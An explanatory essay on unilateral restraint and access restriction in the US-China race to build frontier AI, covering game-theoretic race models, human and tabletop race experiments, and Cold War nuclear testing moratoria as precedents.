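# Unilateral restraint in AI competition and the case for restricting access to frontier models

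## The argument and the terms it uses

Unilateral restraint in AI competition means that one state or company slows down, pauses or withholds a release while its rivals carry on. The subject mainly concerns the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the governments of the United States and China, where the strongest of these companies are based. Several of these frontier labs openly pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Many researchers and some of the labs' chief executives think that the builders of such a system could lose control of it, and that human extinction could result.

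Officials and executives commonly answer proposals to slow down by saying that they cannot do it alone, because a rival would take the lead and the danger would remain. Critics often call slowing down alone "unilateral disarmament", which strictly means giving up a capability, or the effort to gain one, without a matching step by rivals. The same worry about rivals also supports a quite different policy, access restriction, which limits who may use a model, its trained parameters, its outputs or the chips needed to build it.

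### Four premises

The case against slowing down alone runs roughly like this:

1. A lead in AI has great value, and falling behind is costly.
2. A rival will not stop if I stop.
3. The danger therefore remains after I stop, because the rival will create it anyway.
4. I cannot check what the rival does, so I cannot rely on its promise to stop with me.

Anyone who accepts all four has reason to keep going, even if they would prefer a world in which everybody slowed down.

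Few people in power dispute the value of a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how far the idea of a race has spread in Washington. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, lists what the first country to reach AGI might gain, including influence over standards, new markets and military advantage. How long such gains would last depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. This process could widen a lead of a few months until nobody can close it. The advantage may be brief if the process doesn't occur or if rivals can steal what the leader makes.

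The claim about what rivals will do has less support than its popularity suggests. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's roadmap does not prove what Beijing would do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the American technology industry. They also warn that China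 may start racing if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), writes that Americans say China will rush ahead, the Chinese say the same of the Americans, and Europeans could say it of both.

A superintelligence outside human control would threaten everyone, whoever built it, so a single builder could cause a catastrophe even if its rivals paused. A pause by one side may still reduce the danger. Two hurried projects may well be riskier than one, and a rival that learns from the leader's papers and models has less to copy once the leader stops.

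Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The hawkish American think tank NIPP (2026) accuses China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. If that is true, it is a reason to insist on verification, but it doesn't show whether verification could work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more direct objection in 2024, which the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length. He thought either party could break out of a treaty too easily, because being months behind on AGI might mean being behind for good.

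### A phrase from the nuclear debate

The word "unilateralism" dates from 1926 and at first referred to one-sided disarmament. It became widely known in Britain during the argument over the hydrogen bomb. Aneurin Bevan, a leading Labour politician, used "unilateral" at his party's 1957 conference while speaking against an independent British renunciation. In *Britain and the nuclear bombs*, Priestley (1957) adopted the word and defended it, writing that the move would "have to be 'unilateral'" because doomsday might arrive before the nuclear powers agreed on anything. He knew the objection that Britain could not send its ministers "naked to the conference table", but answered that the bomb gave Britain little bargaining power anyway, while giving it up might set a powerful example. This answer suits a country in a weak position, and the owner of the world's leading AI model could hardly use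 it.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which Priestley helped to found, began with a cautious policy paper about steps to take pending negotiations. According to Peace News' *How it nearly went wrong for CND*, the crowds at its launch in February 1958 led its speakers to demand unilateral nuclear disarmament outright. Opponents soon used the position as an accusation. Challinor (1960), in *Zigzag*, records that the Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell called its supporters "neutralists, pacifist, and fellow travellers", and an undated leaflet from a rival youth group was titled *The Soviet Union Needs You! Support Unilateral Disarmament!* Some writers on strategy looked for a middle course. The Cold War article *Unilateral Initiatives* describes smaller steps that a state announces in advance and takes without demanding anything in return, hoping its adversary will do the same. Much of what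 people now propose for AI is closer to those initiatives than to disarmament.

In AI debates, "unilateral disarmament" is usually still an accusation, and not only people who want to go faster make it. The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject on its behalf a ban on new data centers in the United States alone, calling it "a step of unilateral disarmament". They argue that the ban would not stop superintelligence, because companies could put their money into better algorithms or build abroad, and that America would lose military and economic strength in the mere hope that others would follow.

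Leahy and Alfour think it good for a country to ban superintelligence unilaterally, because a system that nobody controls threatens its owner as much as anyone. But they oppose giving up its "precursors" unilaterally, such as data centers and today's models, which have many other uses. For those they want agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. The charge of unilateral disarmament therefore depends on whether the thing given up is an asset, and people dispute whether superintelligence is one.

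Critics also make this charge against proposals that are not unilateral. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, a supporter repeatedly explains that he wants to negotiate a mutual pause, while his opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

### What the argument looks like as a game

A small table shows how much the best choice depends on beliefs about danger. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to restrain or to race. If both restrain, each gets 6. If one races alone and no disaster happens, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race and no disaster happens, each gets 5. If a disaster happens, both get 0. Let p be the chance of disaster when one side races and q the chance when both do. All the numbers are illustrative. Each cell lists A's expected payoff first.

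| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2(1−p), 10(1−p) |
| **A races** | 10(1−p), 2(1−p) | 5(1−q), 5(1−q) |

Three pairs of values for p and q give three different games:

| Chances of disaster | Both restrain | A races alone | A restrains alone | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | 6 | 9 | 1.8 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Stag hunt |
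| p = 0.5, q = 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Restraint is always best |

With the low chances of disaster, A does better by racing whether B restrains (9 against 6) or races (4 against 1.8). The same is true for B, so both race and get 4, though both would prefer the 6 they would get from joint restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game people usually have in mind when they say that nobody can slow down alone.

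At p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, racing against a restrained rival is no longer the better choice, since it yields 5 and restraint yields 6. Racing is still better against a rival who races, yielding 2 where restraint yields 1. In such a stag hunt, each party prefers restraint if the other also restrains, and races only from fear that it will not. If r is the chance that B restrains, restraint gives A 1 + 5r on average and racing gives 2 + 3r, so A should restrain when r is above one half. If losing the race yields 0 instead of the 2 assumed in the table, A needs r to be above two thirds. A fear of losing thus leaves the game a stag hunt but raises the assurance each side needs that the other will restrain, which verification can supply.

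If q rises to 0.9, restraint is the better choice in both columns. A rival's decision to race is then a reason not to race, since a second racer would make disaster almost certain.

In this table, A should answer restraint with restraint when p exceeds 0.4, and answer racing with restraint when q exceeds 0.6 + 0.4p. (A low p with a very high q, say 0.1 and 0.9, gives a game of chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other does not.) These thresholds are high because disaster is valued only a little below losing. If disaster were valued at −50, the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma at a p of about 0.07.

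Published models agree on the main point and differ in the details. Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A cautious country has a chance x of still coming first against an accelerating rival, and both countries lose c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and has the structure of a stag hunt when it is smaller. The model cannot produce a case where restraint is always best, because both countries lose the full c as soon as one accelerates, so a country that holds back against an accelerating rival does not reduce its loss. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

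*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that how likely disaster must be for the race to become a stag hunt depends on the ratio of how bad disaster is to how good winning is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough. If the two are equal, the chance must be 50 percent. One reader objected that the ratio may be smaller for the people who decide, since a leader might hope that superintelligence would save him from aging and death.

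In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing and ask how bad the catastrophe must be for pausing to be rational. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing while the rival races becomes rational only at about 8.9 times that value. In the wide range between those thresholds, the race is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This fits the view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, that the race is a problem of trust.

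None of this settles what each side believes. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, mostly from Western countries, and do not show what leaders in Washington or Beijing would give up. The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If A thinks a race would almost surely end in disaster and B thinks the risk is small, A holds back and B races, and both act rationally given their own estimates.

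### From refusing to slow down to denying access

If a lead is valuable and the rival will not choose to slow down, someone who accepts the four premises can try to slow the rival down as well as race. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, combined the two in August 2026 when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Advocates of caution also argue for restricting rivals' access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in the same essay he urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chip-making machinery out of Chinese hands, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese firms from renting computing power in other countries. The idea of a safety margin connects the two requests. Aschenbrenner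 had argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it and spend the time on making superintelligence safe. On this view, denying a rival access lets the leader slow down without falling behind.

Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in that plan. China might attack before it lets the United States reach superintelligence alone, an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home, and a government with a lead would not have to use it for safety. Another difficulty, according to the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, is that a larger lead makes the leading state more willing to pause but the state behind less willing. If one state has a modest lead (0.1 on their scale), the harm from disaster at which it would join a mutual pause drops from about 1.6 times the value of winning to 0.4, while the threshold for the state behind rises to about 2.8.

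Denial can also serve as a bargaining tool. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual agreement on pacing, which means deliberately improving AI more slowly than one could, without stopping. He thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. His aim differs from simple denial because the threat works only if Washington is willing to withdraw it.

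A restriction can apply to four things: chips, weights, use and outputs. Chips provide compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and governments limit their sale through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. Weights are a model's trained parameters. Anyone who holds them can run and alter the model without the developer's consent, so a lab that wants to keep control must guard them from theft. A lab permanently gives up that control when it publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Use gives a customer less than the weights would, because the customer sends requests to the developer's machines and the developer can refuse a customer or cut one off. Outputs are what the model sends back, and they can be used for distillation, which means training another model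 on them so that it cheaply acquires some of the first model's abilities. Leahy and Alfour say that Chinese developers have used public access to American models in this way to make versions nearly as strong. They count open publication and loosely guarded public access among the ways American companies hand strategic assets to opponents.

A restriction on access may shut out a rival state, the public or one's own government, and it can easily affect more than one of them. A lab that keeps a model from the public makes it harder for a foreign competitor to distill, but also denies access to ordinary users who meant no harm.

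None of these restrictions disarms the party that imposes it. A government that blocks chip exports keeps its own chips, and a lab that withholds a model can still use it and train its successor. Withholding a release is still unilateral restraint, because the lab gives up sales that its competitors may take. A company that refuses to sell to its own government is a harder case. The company loses only a customer, but officials who compare their country with its rivals may see a capability that the other side's government has and theirs lacks.

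## A model of two teams racing to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how developers who have chosen to race decide how much care to take. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. Later work on AI races often starts from its model.

### The rules and the result

Each team in the model has a capability c, its power to build AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

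A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. The first payoff table above, with 10 for winning, 2 for losing and 0 for disaster, corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. If disaster is valued at −50 instead, enmity drops to about 0.13. Fearing disaster more therefore has the same effect on a team's behavior as disliking its rival less.

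Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If both start with full safety, the leader wins. The trailing team can take the lead by cutting its safety by slightly more than Δ, the leader can regain it with a small cut of its own, and the two can keep cutting in turn. To find where this stops, let s be the leader's current safety level.

- If the trailing team accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s.
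- To overtake, it must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, so it can expect almost s − Δ.

The trailing team gains by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The cuts stop once the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the trailing team never gains by overtaking and the leader keeps full safety. The leader's safety is therefore min(1, Δ/e), the same formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

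| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, a team with a larger lead is more cautious, which supports restricting a rival's access to chips and models. Teams are also more cautious when there is less enmity between them, which supports seeking agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

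The two policies can work against each other. Suppose a restriction raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the rival resents it and enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. In this model, a restriction helps only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it, but a real government might prefer to win sooner.

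### What happens if one team holds back

The same rules imply that unilateral restraint can make disaster less likely, though the paper does not discuss this. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, racing leads to an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the leader instead commits to full safety, the trailing team has less reason to cut corners. It overtakes the leader with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20 percent. This contradicts the claim that the danger remains when one side holds back.

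Whether the leader would want to be safely overtaken depends on its enmity, e. At e = 1, the rival's success is worth nothing to the leader. But with an enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.1, racing is worth 0.25 to the leader and being safely overtaken is worth 0.54. This restraint works only if the leader can't easily reverse it. Once the rival has settled at a safety level of about 0.9, the leader could win with a tiny cut to its own safety level, and a rival that expects this will cut further.

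The number of teams also matters. If one of two teams drops out, the other has no rival and no reason to skimp on safety. For larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ and e are both 1 and capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − 1/(n + 1). That is about 83 percent with five teams and 80 percent with four, so one team leaving a crowded race reduces the danger only slightly.

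### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by what their model implied about information. It is safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In that case a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut costs ε/n, because the team bears the added risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The two balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these average chances of disaster when μ is 1:

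| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger throughout this table. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, five teams are slightly safer than two (4.0 against 4.7 percent), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

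Public information does harm mainly when it reveals a close race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states take more risks when they learn that they are close, and can take fewer when they learn that they are far apart. In their model, races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

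This doesn't count against verification itself, because the dangerous information is about how capable a rival is, whereas an inspector needs to know whether the rival is keeping to agreed limits. The two kinds of information may be hard to separate in practice. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it makes public debate about the risks harder.

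### Choosing again and again

In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses only once, whereas real rivals can watch each other, punish cheating and change course. Stafford and Trager (2022) object in a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, that models with only one round of choices cannot show whether the threat of a renewed race would keep both sides to a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries receive this help in return for not seeking nuclear weapons.

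Two states in the model decide each period whether to do AI research. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", which brings lasting gains to the state that makes it and lasting losses to the other. The leader can also give away some of its knowledge.

In one possible bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. Cash would work less well because a leader that paid the laggard to stand still would eventually be so far ahead that it could stop paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to start racing again. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, and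 Stafford and Trager think that leaving some room for petty cheating might even persuade a laggard to join.

The size of the lead affects this bargain differently depending on how much ordinary AI progress is worth. If it is worth little, a state far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. If it is worth more, the laggard keeps going however far behind it is, and a bargain may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard refuses at a gap of one discovery, both states accept at two, and the leader refuses at three or more because it no longer fears being caught.

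A policy of widening the lead could therefore end the leader's interest in a deal. Companies already earn a lot from ordinary AI, so the case in which a distant rival gives up looks less realistic. But research in this model carries a fixed risk of accident, so neither state can choose to be more careful. *The IAEA Solution* shows how two states might avoid a race but does not settle how safely the remaining developer would work.

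Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated version of their game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries benefit from AI in the meantime. If both know which round is the last, they race from the start. Neither would hold back in the final round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on. With no known end, both can be kept at the slower pace by the threat that if one accelerates, the other will accelerate permanently. This requires that they benefit more in the meantime from the slower pace than from a mutual race, and it works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. The model keeps this chance constant. If it instead rises as the technology matures, the threat deters less over time, which suggests that an agreement would be easier to keep if the two countries made it early.

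### Whether greater danger slows a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that think disaster would be worse take more care. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a race that has already begun. His players decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it. Put simply, if deploying first is worth V, coming second is worth S and the expected cost of catastrophe is R, the choice is between V − R and S − R. R cancels out, leaving a difference of V − S. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss. Tan calls the conditions in which they do so the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects that accidents short of extinction would not stop the race.

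This assumes that R is the same whatever a player does. If a second racer adds to the danger, or if a rival left alone would work more carefully, holding back lowers R, and R no longer cancels out. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race, when both sides can still choose whether to start one, while he describes a race in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. If he is right, warnings about the danger would help most before a race starts.

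Tan proposes two remedies. Legal liability would make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, and prize-sharing would give the loser part of the winner's gains. The liability would have to equal twice the harm to each player, because two players suffer it. Tan admits that nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but argues that the prospect of paying for smaller accidents would still deter unsafe deployment. Liability might restrain companies in one country, but the United States and China have no common court to enforce it, so prize-sharing seems more useful between states.

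Competition among companies can produce the same self-defeating behavior. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number, so limiting computing power could reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another.

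Some models assume what they conclude. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. It gets this result by assuming that countries care more about being ahead of their rival than about absolute safety. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is an asset has no reason to accept that assumption.

### An argument from the racers' own assumptions

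In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who support a race, who say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to arrive as a sudden leap and overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept all this for the sake of argument and draw three consequences.

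Rendall and colleagues also see two of these dangers: an attack by a rival and abuse of the system by those who control it at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid the risk of an attack on its data centers only if it kept a huge project secret, or if its adversaries failed to see the stakes or thought they could win the race themselves. In that last case, American victory would be far from assured. Losing control of the system also becomes more dangerous, since a system that could defeat a superpower's military could defeat its owner's. They therefore treat the race as a problem of trust between the two governments.

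This is a strong reply to people who expect a sudden and decisive victory. It is weaker against those who expect gradual gains, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that thinks a loss of control is very unlikely could agree that it would be a catastrophe and race anyway, although it would still have to worry about an attack. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead always makes the leader safer, but if Katzke and Futerman are right, it may also give the other side a reason to attack.

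### How people behave in simulated races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race, whereas formal models assume that players calculate well. Participants played online in pairs, each as a company, and the analysis covered 338 of them. In every round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often it had chosen Unsafe, the more likely it was to lose everything. That risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent for a company that always chose Unsafe, depending on the version of the game.

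Players chose Unsafe about as often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers had expected both to matter. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level and had last played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, which fits the idea that a lead lets a team be more cautious, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these later findings are exploratory. Their players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

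*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports similar races between language models. The models responded differently to risk and to their opponents, and rewording the same game could change how they played. These results are therefore a poor guide to what governments would do.

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a full session takes four to five hours, and its designers have failed to find a much shorter version that works. Over four years and 43 games, facilitators saw players repeatedly make international agreements but often struggle to make them robust. They also found that races destabilized the simulated world, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. These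 lessons are mostly evidence of what can happen when people see the whole situation at once. The designers decided how dangerous racing would be, and players didn't have to answer to voters or shareholders.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND in which beliefs about the prize also mattered. Participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

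### Whether talk of a race creates one

Like Rendall and colleagues, Werner (2024) warns in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that talk of a race may start one, and calls the rhetoric of American AI companies a self-fulfilling prophecy. The companies use it to seek support from Washington, but Chinese leaders hear it too. If those leaders believe that whoever loses the race will be permanently subordinate, they have reason to speed up or to stop the other side by force. Each side then takes the other's response as proof that it was right. In the two-team model, such talk can reduce safety by making teams mind losing more and by making a rival seem closer than it is.

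Werner points to China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and to China's $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But both measures followed American export controls, so they are better evidence that China responds to restrictions than that it responds to speeches. She concedes that companies could reasonably warn of a race if China were fully committed to one and the United States lagged behind. So whether a warning is prudent or self-fulfilling depends on what China is doing.

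The story of a race can affect domestic policy even if nobody in Beijing believes it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use it to oppose safety rules, on the principle "win first, tidy up later". He replies that leads in AI don't last and that good rules need not slow developers much. For the second claim he cites a US government pilot program in which 67 percent of participants said a risk-management framework had streamlined their work. If safety measures slowed developers so little, developers would gain little by skipping them, and the model's central trade-off between safety and speed would almost disappear. But the precautions a superintelligence might need are much more demanding than a framework for managing ordinary risks, so the pilot is weak evidence of how much they would slow a developer.

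## Weapons given up without waiting for a rival, 1958 to 1991

During the Cold War, governments that deeply distrusted each other sometimes stopped testing weapons, renounced them or withdrew them before any treaty bound their rival to do the same. Three of these cases show what governments lost by acting first and how the other side responded.

### A pause in nuclear testing

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to follow. Moscow gave up little by stopping, because it had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records that in July he was inclined to have officials add any tests they really needed,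 since he would probably soon have to decide whether to stop testing. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own.

Both sides then hurried to test before the deadline. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between the superpowers, the Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more after the talks opened. Eisenhower let the late tests pass, remarking that there had recently been "more testing than thinking". An AI pause announced months in advance could set off a similar rush.

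The two governments suspended nuclear explosions but kept their arsenals and went on designing weapons. When the agreed suspension expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test but promised to give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He had also approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

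His advisers disagreed about the likely effects of the pause. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, expected it to put the United States at a military disadvantage. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought a freeze would favor the country with the better weapons. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, worried more about world opinion. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from an August 1958 meeting records the argument that isolation was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack "so long as we retain our retaliatory power".

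The plan was to negotiate a permanent ban during the pause, and American scientists at first thought that seismographs could detect violations. Data from the last American tests weakened that belief. *Summary of Print Volume III*, part of the State Department's official history, reports that experts had expected to detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons and above with 80 to 90 percent confidence. The new data raised that threshold to 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, usually offered three a year and said that more would amount to spying.

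American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated, because exposure would have been too embarrassing. But officials under the new president, John F. Kennedy, increasingly feared that it might cheat in future. After a hostile summit over Berlin in June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to end the talks so that Moscow seemed responsible. The Soviet Union acted first, announcing on August 30 that it would resume testing. It exploded a device two days later, and in October set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful ever tested. In a State Department record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official estimated that Soviet preparations had begun in the spring and that design work had continued vigorously since 1958.

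The United States resumed underground tests on September 15, but the tests were hastily arranged and poorly instrumented. It could not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. In an address transcribed in Footage Farm's *President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing* (1962), Kennedy said that a nation refraining from tests "obviously cannot match the gains of a nation conducting tests". In January 1963 he ruled out another indefinite moratorium.

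The episode supports those who distrust unverified promises, although the damage was limited. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Jerome Wiesner, one of Kennedy's science advisers, still thought after the Soviet tests that the country would be safe without testing in the atmosphere. A Soviet negotiator said Moscow had resumed testing because the United States was ahead and a freeze would preserve its lead. That fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that the side that is behind is less willing to pause. It also makes the original Soviet proposal hard to explain, as McDonnell acknowledges.

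### Small steps that invite a reply

While the moratorium was failing, some American scholars were working out how rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This includes unwritten restraint, in which each side refrains from something for as long as the other does. Such restraint can begin quickly and needs no ratification, but each side must guess what the other thinks they have agreed. Schelling therefore argued that when limits are not negotiated, simple ones work best. For example, it is easier to recognize a halt to all tests than a reduction in their number.

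The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and set it out at length in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under GRIT, a state:

- announces a small conciliatory step in advance and invites the rival to match it in some way;
- takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything;
- makes the step easy to observe, and keeps enough weapons to retaliate;
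- takes larger steps if the rival responds, and resists firmly if the rival exploits the opening.

The state should keep taking steps for a while even if its rival does not respond, because a suspicious rival may at first think they are a trick. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* stresses that each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Osgood's own examples were modest. *Osgood urges Tocsin to continue pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper report, mentions withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

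GRIT suits a stag hunt, where one side can take a small step, at little risk, to reassure its rival that restraint would be matched. Such reassurance would not change the rival's choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

Kennedy tried something close to GRIT on June 10, 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again unless another country did. The Diplomat's *Strategic reassurance an important agenda* (2014) recounts that the main Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, that Moscow stopped jamming an American broadcast of it, and that Khrushchev matched the initiative. On August 5 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

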